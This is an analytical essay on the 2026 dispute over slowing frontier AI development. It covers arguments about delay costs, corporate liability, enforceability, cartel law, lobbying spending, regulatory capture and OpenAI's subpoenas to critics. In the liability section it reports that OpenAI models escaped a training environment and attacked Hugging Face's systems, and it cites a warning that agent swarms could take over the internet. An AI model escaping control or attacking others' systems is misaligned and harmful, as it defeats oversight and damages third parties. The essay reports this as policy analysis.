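His argument needs three premises: that better AI will bring medical treatments and economic growth sooner than people could manage without it, that people die or stay poor while they wait, and that a slowdown makes them wait longer. Together these imply that a slowdown kills people, even if nobody can ever name them. Leading the Future made the point more mildly when it launched, promising to oppose policies that "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Trump emphasizes the economic benefits. He told Huang that AI is "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" in a phone call that Huang put on speaker at a conference, according to The Straits Times'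 *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026).

Waiting has a downside that supporters of a pause often overlook. Amodei argues that most of the benefit would still arrive. Even if AI progress froze, he said, companies are using "maybe only 5% or 10%" of the technology's possible value (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown*). That figure is a guess, and it does not fully answer the argument, because wider use of today's models will not cure a disease if the cure requires a more capable model.

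A bigger problem is that the argument leaves out the deaths that delay might prevent. Roughly 60 million people die each year. If frontier AI would soon prevent a tenth of those deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.07 percentage points.

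So whether delay is worthwhile depends largely on how likely one thinks a catastrophe is. Huang told CBS News on 18 September that there was a 0% chance of AI ending the world by 2030. If the risk is zero, delay is pure loss, but if it is 1%, a year's delay that removed a tenth of it would be worth having. The Next Web's *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (2026) points out that the developers don't claim the risk is zero, and Huang's estimate doesn't cover the years after 2030.

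Opponents can also doubt that waiting makes anyone safer, even if they don't accept Huang's figure of zero. If safety researchers learn little during a pause because they have no stronger models to study, people die because of the delay and AI is no safer at the end of it. Amodei himself says this was true in 2023, but he thinks it no longer is. The main disagreement between the two sides is whether it is still true.

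Some enthusiasts for fast progress also deny that pacing means arriving later. Rao (2026) uses the slogan "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI" in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*. Both camps can draw on the history of nuclear power. Andreessen blames excessive caution for the West's failure to build more reactors. But the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many voters against nuclear power, so an industry that wants to move fast has its own reasons to avoid an early disaster.

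### Companies can pace themselves

Zuckerberg made the most careful case for leaving the pace to each company, in a post on 15 September. It comes down to this:

1. Customers will not use AI agents that ignore their instructions or work against them.
2. Courts make companies pay for the harm their products do.
3. A developer that trains its models carelessly will therefore lose money, and it can slow down by itself whenever it needs to.
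4. So the industry needs no coordinated slowdown.

Huang goes further and concludes that no new laws are needed either. He said a company that finds its product unsafe should stop and fix it, but otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". He calls the choice between speed and safety false.

Zuckerberg gave the example of Meta's Muse agent, which the company held back for several months to make it safe and secure, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote. The delay presumably put Meta at some disadvantage, so it supports the argument. But Muse is a consumer product, whose customers would notice faults quickly. The delay does not show that Meta would slow the training of a more capable model while its rivals kept going, and Meta is one of the four developers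 that have weakened or dropped their promises to pause at danger thresholds.

The standard objection is that buyers do not bear the harm done to third parties. In July 2026, OpenAI models that had escaped from a training environment attacked the computer systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The incident had nothing to do with whether OpenAI's customers liked its products. Amodei wrote that within 6–12 months a swarm of such agents could be capable of taking over the whole internet and causing hundreds of billions of dollars or more in damage, according to Boak (2026), in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'*.

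Liability is supposed to fill this gap, because a victim can sue whether or not they bought anything. Zuckerberg said that developers face "significant liability", and Sacks wants to rely on product liability instead of an approval process. Constantin notes that from 9 December 2026 the European Union will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so victims will not need to prove negligence.

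Liability works well for ordinary accidents, which are frequent enough for companies to learn from and small enough for them to pay for, but it works badly for the disasters that supporters of pacing worry about. No company can pay more than it owns, so beyond that point a larger disaster costs it nothing extra. Courts also can't order compensation until the harm has happened. Someone who thinks such disasters are very unlikely can reasonably accept these limits, so Zuckerberg's argument depends on the dispute over risk more than it appears to.

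Zuckerberg also asked companies to commit "the significant majority of compute" to serving people instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human help. This is close to Amodei's position, since one of his main reasons for pacing development is AI's growing role in building its successors. Unlike Amodei, Zuckerberg would let each company set its own limit, without outside checks.

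### Nobody could enforce a halt

In 2023 Sundar Pichai and Andrew Ng both said that a pause would need governments. Andreessen gave a reason to doubt that governments could enforce one. He wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* that anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source code, and that stopping them would take policing so draconian that no free society would be left to protect. He was writing about keeping AI away from criminals, but the same reasoning applies to a halt.

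Opponents of a halt argue that it would reduce the danger only if every capable developer observed it. They say outsiders cannot reliably tell who is training what, so a developer could cheat and gain ground on those that comply.

Huang has since supplied some evidence for the middle premise, though he did not mention a halt. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "no company alone can stop smuggling" of advanced chips. He was defending Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that press reports linked to the possible diversion of chips to China. If the United States can't keep track of chips it already restricts, it would struggle to verify what foreign developers do with them.

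Nobody trains a frontier model on a laptop, so Andreessen's picture of a government monitoring every computer is misleading. Training one takes many thousands of specialised chips, which very few companies can design or make, in data centres that use enormous amounts of electricity. An American regulator would have to watch only a handful of developers, and could put inspectors in their offices. Huang testified that Nvidia had developed and deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling, and he asked for government and industry to work together on the problem. If that partnership can trace smuggled chips, it might also help to verify a halt.

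Opponents can reply that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability, so any threshold based on chips would soon be out of date, and that much of the progress comes from research inside the companies, which leaves few traces in a data centre. Both replies have some force, but more against pacing, where an inspector has to judge whether research is going slowly enough, than against a pause, where an inspector only has to check whether a large training run is under way. A halt also looks far more practical among American developers than worldwide, and an opponent who concedes this has to rely on the argument about China.

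### A coordinated slowdown would be a cartel

Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop pretending that the government must suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Andreessen had warned in 2023 of a cartel that the government would protect from competition.

Developers compete mainly by releasing better models. An agreement on pace would limit how fast those models improve, and competitors who agree to limit what they offer are forming a cartel, whatever their motives. Customers would pay the same for weaker models, while the leading companies could worry less about falling behind.

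Four paying users made a version of this argument in a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, filed in a federal court in California on 18 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). They say the companies agreed to slow AI down, which reduced the value of subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one.

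Companies can endorse the same policy without agreeing with each other to carry it out, though those remarks do look awkward side by side. By December, OpenAI and Anthropic had still not settled when to slow down. The plaintiffs may find it hard to prove that an agreement existed, let alone that it made anyone's subscription worse.

Supporters of pacing object to the comparison because cartel law is meant to stop companies from harming the public by withholding something useful and harmless. Developers who agreed on safety limits would be withholding something they believe to be dangerous, and most of the people they protected would not be their customers.

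American courts have been unsympathetic to this kind of defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' association that had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price. The association argued that price competition would lead to shoddy, unsafe buildings, but the Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and a profession could not overrule it by declaring competition dangerous. The ruling suggests that Amodei is right to want a waiver and that Altman's readiness to go ahead without one is risky for OpenAI.

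Sacks's own position has a difficulty. According to Constantin, he told the two chief executives that the easiest way for them to avoid superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Taken literally, that is an agreement between competitors, and it could need the waiver he refuses them. If he meant only that each company should stop on its own, he was asking each to accept the risk that the other would continue.

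### The premises of the China argument

Nearly all the opponents use the fifth argument. Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would dominate it globally. When Leading the Future launched, Collin McCune, who runs government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, said that the wrong policies would risk "ceding the future of AI" and leave the country poorer and less secure, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Trump said that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres, and that China might even be behind it. Huang told the Senate that "America must win the global AI competition".

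Spelled out, the argument needs all of these premises:

1. The United States leads China in frontier AI, by a margin small enough to lose during a slowdown.
2. A slowdown would hold back American developers much more than Chinese ones.
3. China would not agree to slow down as well, or would break its promise.
4. The country that leads in frontier AI gains a large and lasting economic and military advantage.
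5. A Chinese lead would be worse than whatever dangers come from moving fast.

Huang adds the premise that America is best served when the world's AI infrastructure runs on American technology, which suits Nvidia. Someone can accept the five premises above and still reject this one, because selling advanced chips abroad can also help competitors catch up.

### The right to campaign

Opponents of a slowdown have a defence of their political spending that does not depend on these arguments being right. They argue that new rules can destroy a company's business, so legislators should hear from the company before passing them. The company also knows things that legislators do not. Elon Musk, who supports a slowdown, made a similar point, saying it was "quite difficult for someone in the government" without deep technical understanding to judge whether a model should be released, Huamani reported.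 Opponents of a slowdown add that if companies stay silent while the other side organises, legislators will hear only that side.

The law firmly protects the companies' right to campaign. The US First Amendment protects the right to petition the government, and since 2010 the Supreme Court has let companies spend without limit on elections if they act independently of candidates. An older case fits the AI campaigns even better. In the 1950s, a group of railroads hired a public relations firm to turn legislators and the public against truckers, partly through groups that only looked independent. The Supreme Court ruled in 1961 that antitrust law does not stop competitors from lobbying together, even to damage a rival industry.

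This protects supporters of a slowdown just as much. According to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers who sued the four developers object only to the companies arranging a slowdown among themselves, not to their asking Congress or the White House for regulation.

Leading the Future says it is responding to "a vast force" and calls itself "the counterforce". Its opponents do have a lot of money. Politico reported in 2024 that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021. That is almost nine times what outside donors are known to have given Leading the Future. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has spent several hundred million dollars on AI safety. It is funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin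 Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2023 Politico found that it was also funding a programme that placed AI advisers in congressional offices.

These sums are not directly comparable to super PAC money. The Buterin figure is the tokens' paper value when he donated them, and the institute would have received less by selling so many at once. Both organisations spend much of their money on research and grants, not on changing laws. The industry's network entered elections first, so Leading the Future was not responding to a comparable rival when it launched.

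Public First's spending has since made it much easier to defend the claim that the opposition is well funded. But some of Public First's money comes from Anthropic and its staff, so the contest is hard to describe as an industry defending itself against outsiders.

### Disagreements among the opponents

The people making this case all oppose a coordinated slowdown but agree on little else, and they disagree most about how dangerous AI is. Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity "a HOAX". Reports of Huang's reply differ. The Straits Times, carrying a Bloomberg report, wrote that he agreed with the president, while The Next Web wrote that he did not adopt the word and called apocalyptic predictions ungrounded in science. At the same event, Huang praised the courage of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic with a warning that AI companies were "gambling with our lives".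 Yann LeCun mocked the warnings. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes him recalling that in 2019 Amodei had considered GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards, too dangerous to release openly. The investor Michael Burry thought there was nothing meaningful to slow down, because language models are not general intelligence.

They also disagree about when a company should stop. Huang had said that companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control, and later advised going as fast as possible regardless of anyone else. At Dreamforce, a Salesforce conference, he recommended both pausing for unsafe products and speed for everything else, so The Next Web overstates the change when it calls his later advice the opposite. Zuckerberg has been more consistent. He was still saying in late September that companies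 could pause over safety concerns, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

They disagree more about the role of government. Huang wants no new laws, and Sacks wants the courts to apply product liability. Leading the Future has endorsed state safety laws that it once seemed likely to fight. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART" president, and boasted that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Boak adds that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models, a much more intrusive measure than most of the laws Huang considers unnecessary.

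Trump and Sacks disagree about whom regulation would hurt. Sacks suspects that the companies asking for regulation are trying to secure their own position. Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy".

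## The critics' case: money and pressure are used to delay regulation

Critics of the campaigns think the arguments against slowing down matter less than who pays to spread them. They say companies with a lot to gain from fast AI development are delaying rules until the technology is too widespread and profitable to restrain. These critics include Public Citizen, which tracks corporate money in politics; the Tech Oversight Project; and Encode, a small non-profit that worked on California's frontier AI safety law, SB 53. Several academics who study corporate influence agree with much of this. Most of their evidence concerns resistance to reporting rules and safety standards, and much less concerns resistance to a pause.

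### Why delay is worth paying for

A company that opposes a rule benefits from delaying it, even if legislators later pass it unchanged. If complying would cost $1 billion a year, a two-year delay saves the company $2 billion. The people the rule would protect each have far less at stake, so they organise slowly or not at all.

Legislators therefore hear mostly from industry. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. Also in 2023, senior members of the European Commission held 77% of their registered meetings on AI with industry.

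Sledge reports that Public Citizen calls super PACs that follow the Fairshake model "corporate supremacist". Such a committee works to spare its donors from certain rules, not to advance a party or ideology, and it may get its way without spending anything if legislators fear it. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, calls OpenAI and Leading the Future "two sides of the same coin", because Leading the Future spends against candidates who would pass the strongest safety laws and OpenAI also opposes those laws. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois safety bill SB 315 makes that harder to argue, unless one considers the bill weak.

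### The deny-and-delay pattern

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes a "Deny and Delay Playbook" that industries used in the disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. The companies disputed the harm, promoted biased science, and told the press that there was not yet enough evidence to act. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared a further step, in which companies that can no longer avoid rules altogether steer governments towards weak rules or self-regulation.

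| Step | Tobacco and fossil fuels | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispute the harm | Cigarette makers insisted for decades that nobody had proved smoking caused cancer | Jensen Huang put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at 0% |
| Ask for more evidence | A 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute defined victory as the public recognising "uncertainties" in climate science | Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in 2024 that new rules should wait until people understand what risks AI adds to those of existing software |
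| Fund the research | From 1954, cigarette makers paid for studies through a joint research committee | Technology companies fund university labs and supply them with computing power |
| Propose weaker rules | The industry accepted a mild warning label in 1965, in a law that barred states from requiring a stronger one | OpenAI asked California to treat some federal and international agreements as compliance with SB 53 |

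Internal documents made the tobacco case so damning. "Doubt is our product," an executive at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969 memo. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the major American companies had deceived the public for decades about dangers they knew of. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately from the late 1970s, while the company stressed uncertainty in its advertisements. Casper and colleagues quote S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco who had helped run its campaign and later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay".

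The comparison with AI fails in some important ways. By the mid-1950s, researchers had counted deaths among smokers and non-smokers, whereas the catastrophe that supporters of a pause fear has not happened. Climate change is a closer parallel, because scientists predicted the damage before they could detect it. But they could calculate it from well-understood physics, and nobody has an equivalent for AI. Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe meaningless, since there are no past cases to check them against. Society also loses very little when people give up cigarettes, while slowing AI could delay medical progress.

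Another difference is that the heads of several AI developers have told the public that their products might kill everyone, which no cigarette maker did. The first step of the pattern fits Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz much better than it fits OpenAI, and it hardly fits Anthropic.

Casper and colleagues print three unlabelled quotations and invite readers to guess which one is about AI. One comes from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another from Fred Singer's 1990 case against action on climate change, and the third from a 2024 letter in which members of Congress criticised SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor then vetoed. The quotations sound alike, but that proves little, because anyone who honestly thought the evidence was thin would have used much the same words, and sometimes the evidence is thin. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson,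 2026) describes new technologies, from the printing press to elevators and comic books, that people first marvelled at, then feared and then rushed to regulate. Dickinson and Casper's group draw opposite lessons from history partly because they pick different examples.

The more useful argument in the Casper paper does not depend on anyone's motives. The paper separates substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register models, assess risks and report incidents. Ignorance about AI's dangers can be a legitimate, though not always decisive, reason to postpone substantive rules. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because they produce the missing evidence. Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules that governments could adopt without first agreeing on which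 risks are real.

When a company says there is too little evidence but fights a rule that would supply some, there is reason to doubt its sincerity. It may simply object to the paperwork, or it may fear that the reports will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the reports would lead to stricter rules only if the information persuaded legislators, which is how evidence-based policy is supposed to work.

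A pause, however, is among the most substantive forms of regulation. By the paper's reasoning, lack of evidence is a legitimate argument against a pause, even when the person making it owns Nvidia shares. The paper therefore supports the charge that companies use money to delay regulation much more strongly against those that resist reporting rules than against those that oppose a pause.

### Who pays for the research

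Companies that regulation would affect do or fund much of the research on AI. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS 2023, a leading AI conference. Casper and colleagues also cite a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, which found that a large majority of the computer science professors examined had at some point worked for or taken money from a big technology company. The study covered only four leading universities, and most of the work involved was technical and had no bearing on policy.

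*A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, published by seventeen researchers in 2024, argued that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. According to Casper and colleagues, five of the seventeen had business ties that the article did not disclose. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of several AI companies. The authors later added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations but did not name the affiliations, which is a poor way to disclose a conflict of interest. The article also called for incident reporting and for work on transparency requirements, which suggests that its aim was not only to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues object that it gave regulators no definite part in the reporting.

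Companies can gain influence through funding without changing researchers' views. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies can find researchers who already agree with them and offer them professorships, seats on advisory boards or time off teaching. The researchers stay honest, but policymakers hear from them more often than from colleagues who disagree. The critics can therefore be right even if the scholars are sincere. These ties are also difficult to avoid. One interviewee recalled asking a group of people at an AI ethics conference, all of them very critical of corporate influence, how many had ever been affiliated with DeepMind, and a large percentage had.

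*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs that companies overwhelm regulators with favourable research. It examined the sources cited in 2,664 substantial comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten federal agencies. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that industry captures regulators through public comments alone.

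This is good but narrow evidence against one version of the charge. Tran and colleagues left out reports attached to comments as supplements, which is where a company would naturally put a study it had paid for. They also counted sources without checking whether each was sound. And a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite sources in a public comment.

### What seventeen interviews found

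Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy organisations in January and February 2024. One of the 17 interviews was with a group. Nobody they approached worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The lead author showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

| Channel | What it means | Interviews that named it |
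| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, events for legislators | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, who then influence policymakers | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding information or releasing it selectively | 9 |
| Status | Policymakers' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
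| Media capture | Influencing journalists or paying for coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign contributions, and favours to officials | 4 |

The experts described agenda-setting in which companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose an "AI arms race" with China. An example of information management was OpenAI publishing much less about GPT-4 than about earlier models.

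The study's low figure for donations is already dated, because Leading the Future launched about 18 months after the last interview. No expert in the study thought companies were privately threatening policymakers.

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as industry influence that leads to a policy against the public interest, so identifying capture requires knowing what the public interest is. Their interviewees named 14 goals for regulation. Most did not believe that American policy on general-purpose AI had been captured, though many worried about how much influence companies had. Most feared that capture would lead to rules that were too weak, or to no rules.

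Interviews can show what well-informed people believe about a process that happens mostly in private, but not how often companies use a channel or whether it changed any law. The sample was not random, nobody from a developer was there to dispute the answers, and the list may have prompted people to mention things they would not have raised themselves.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, identified 27 mechanisms of capture and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were shaping the public narrative and evading or contesting the law. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* likens the techniques to those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. The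 articles covered the period around large international AI events, when companies are especially vocal, so the count is weak evidence about ordinary months. A bigger difficulty is that executives who say regulation stifles innovation sound the same whether or not they believe it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

The critics' most vivid example of pressure comes from a lawsuit rather than from lobbying or elections. In 2025 OpenAI was fighting a suit by Elon Musk, who accused it of betraying its charitable mission by becoming a for-profit business. Encode, which has three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. It was also campaigning for SB 53, which the California legislature was still debating.

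In the United States, a party to a lawsuit can use a subpoena to demand documents from people outside the case. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that OpenAI served two that August, one on Encode and one on its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. A sheriff's deputy delivered them as Calvin and his wife were sitting down to dinner. In *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025), Calvin says OpenAI wanted all of his private communications about SB 53.

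Tyler Johnston, who founded the watchdog group the Midas Project, got a similar visit in Oklahoma. OpenAI demanded every document he had about its governance and investors. Johnston said this amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring. He wrote that if the company had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have answered "man I wish". Several other small groups that had criticised the restructuring also faced subpoenas and complaints from OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

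Calvin waited until the governor had signed SB 53 before going public on 10 October. He said that Musk does not fund Encode and that OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate its critics. In response, Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, condemned "the dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work.

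Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that subpoenas are a normal way to gather information. He wrote that Encode had taken Musk's side in court without fully disclosing its funders, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether Encode was working with a competitor. He also said that using a sheriff's deputy is standard procedure and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The Decoder also reports that Ann O'Leary, an OpenAI lawyer, said the critics kept dodging questions about who paid them and whether those backers held stakes in rivals worth billions of dollars.

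That explains why OpenAI asked about money and Musk, but it explains much less well why the company wanted everything Calvin had written about SB 53, a state bill. Those emails might have revealed a rival's involvement, but so would communications with Musk and his companies, which OpenAI could have requested on their own. The breadth of the demands is the strongest evidence for Calvin's reading, though overbroad requests are also common in American litigation.

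Calvin and Kwon also disagree about what OpenAI did to the bill. The company had written to the governor's office asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined a framework such as the European Union's code of practice. Kwon described the request as harmonisation with other standards, while Calvin thought it could have exempted OpenAI and other large developers from the law's main requirements. Both could be right, because a company that follows the European code still has real obligations, but a voluntary agreement with a federal agency might demand much less than SB 53.

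The subpoenas produced few documents, as far as the groups have said. Encode formally refused to hand over any, saying that Musk did not fund it, and OpenAI had not responded by 10 October. Johnston avoided producing everything OpenAI wanted, at least for a time. When he then tried to buy legal insurance, every insurer turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk, according to *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, an article in The Verge. He called this "another way of constraining speech".

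The court had restrained OpenAI on other matters. In late August, a magistrate judge blocked, for the time being, OpenAI's discovery requests about Musk's $97.4 billion offer for the company and Meta's part in it (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). OpenAI completed its restructuring that October (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*), and the following January a judge sent Musk's claims to a jury trial (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*). It is unclear whether OpenAI ever formally withdrew its demands on the non-profits.

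If the subpoena was meant to stop SB 53, it failed. But a company worth half a trillion dollars can send a subpoena at almost no cost, while a group with three employees has to find a lawyer to respond. Whatever OpenAI's lawyers intended, other small groups may now be more reluctant to criticise the company.

### How the companies' replies hold up

Companies can answer that they report their political spending as the law requires, and mostly they do. Anyone can look up the four people who supplied nearly all of Leading the Future's money, whereas the tobacco industry hid behind supposedly independent research bodies. But the critics object largely to what the law allows. Build American AI does not have to name its donors, and lobbyists do not have to disclose what they ask for in private conversations. Most of the experts who spoke to Wei and colleagues doubted that transparency rules would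 be enough to curb industry influence.

The companies can also say that they are sincere, and some opponents of AI rules plainly are. Dickinson, a law professor, argues that the general law of contract, fraud and negligence can handle AI, and that legislators know too little to write rules for a technology that changes so fast. He also expects large technology companies to shape any special rules to suit themselves. So he accepts much of the critics' account of how organised industries beat a scattered public, but concludes that governments should write fewer rules for them to capture. People held such views long before AI companies existed to pay for them. The critics' best response is that Andreessen Horowitz can profit from promoting an argument it did not invent.

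Critics also take money from AI fortunes. Anthropic and its employees fund much of the Public First network, and Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute a large gift of cryptocurrency. The study by Wei and colleagues came out of RAND, a research institute that Politico reported in 2023 had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. Dismissing all research with an interested funder would mean dismissing much of the critics' own, so it makes more sense to treat funding as a reason to check an argument carefully before judging it.

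### What would separate bought delay from honest disagreement

The clearest proof would be an internal document showing that a company privately accepted what it publicly denied. The tobacco comparison would be much stronger if, for example, Nvidia's analysts had told Huang there was a serious chance of catastrophe before he put the chance at 0%. A plan to postpone a bill by calling for more research, whatever the research found, would be nearly as damaging.

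Some disclosed documents show a milder inconsistency, between supporting regulation in general and objecting to particular rules. *Time* reported in 2023 that, while the EU was deciding which systems its AI Act would regulate most strictly, OpenAI had sent European officials a paper arguing that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not inherently high-risk. By the time the paper became public, Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. Wei and colleagues similarly write that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. These inconsistencies do not show that anyone concealed a known danger, and neither the Casper paper nor the Wei study relies on a document that does.

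Another test of sincerity doesn't require access to internal files. People who sincerely want more evidence should be able to say what evidence would change their minds, and should change their position when it arrives. The cigarette makers never did, however many studies came out. In his essay, Casado says he would support new rules once researchers understood the risks that AI adds, but he doesn't say who would decide when that condition is met.

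## The case that the call to slow down is itself lobbying

Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans gave Leading the Future $75 million. When Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace, the heads of three rival developers agreed with him within hours. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) notes that by November a White House accord was recommending steps similar to the first part of his plan. Some critics therefore consider this appeal a more effective industry campaign than Leading the Future's. They think the leading developers want rules that would protect them from competitors, and that talk of catastrophe makes the request hard to refuse.

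### How a company can profit from regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the theory behind this charge in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", whereas many economists had assumed that governments regulate to protect the public. In his account, companies seek regulation because a government can give them things they cannot get for themselves: subsidies, barriers against newcomers, restrictions on substitute products and control over prices. In return, companies offer politicians votes and money.

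Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. States tended to allow heavier trucks both where farmers owned a lot of them and where railroads had less to fear from trucks because they mostly carried freight over long distances. He also pointed out that the board regulating American airlines had not let in a new major carrier since 1938.

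Rules can favour established companies by costing every company the same amount. A safety audit needs much the same lawyers, engineers and paperwork whether the developer is large or small. Suppose that complying with a new law costs $20 million a year. The table shows that cost as a share of three imaginary developers' annual budgets.

| Design of the rule | Large developer ($20 billion) | Mid-sized developer ($600 million) | Small developer ($100 million) |
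| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone bears the $20 million cost | 0.1% | 3.3% | 20% |
| The cost rises in proportion to budget | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Developers with budgets under $500 million are exempt | 0.1% | 3.3% | 0% |

In the first case, the large developer benefits overall if losing its small competitors raises its profit by more than $20 million a year. The exemption protects the small developer, but the mid-sized one, which is more likely to become a rival, still pays a share 33 times as large as the leader's.

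Still, compliance costs don't keep most companies away from the frontier. A company that needs billions of dollars for chips and data centres won't quit because compliance adds $20 million. The flat cost mainly hurts developers nowhere near the frontier, and lawmakers can exempt them without sacrificing much safety.

Companies gain more if they help write the tests. Regulators need people who understand frontier models, and most of those people work for developers, so the resulting standard is likely to resemble what those developers already do. The political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) makes this complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, saying that Amodei wants the government to impose on everyone the testing and auditing that Anthropic has already adopted.

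Some competitors could not meet certain requirements no matter how much they spent. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Ball (2025) points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that the model's developer therefore often cannot monitor how people use it, and cannot stop them from removing its safeguards. A law that required such monitoring would have little effect on Anthropic, but it could effectively ban open models, even those of a developer as rich as Meta.

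The argument that calls to slow down are lobbying doesn't require anyone to be lying. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described how Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on selling alcohol on Sundays, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans were good for business. Andreessen borrowed the comparison in *Why AI Will Save the World* and cast AI chief executives as the bootleggers. Several of Amodei's critics think he is motivated by both conviction and business interest.

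### Freezing the lead

Sacks has accused the developers of wanting a cartel. He and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have also repeatedly pointed out that a slowdown arranged by the leading developers could lock in their lead, according to *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026). The technology investor Gavin Baker was gentler, telling his followers that Amodei was surely sincere but that the proposals would also be good for Amodei's business. He added, "I do not want a few humans in control of intelligence."

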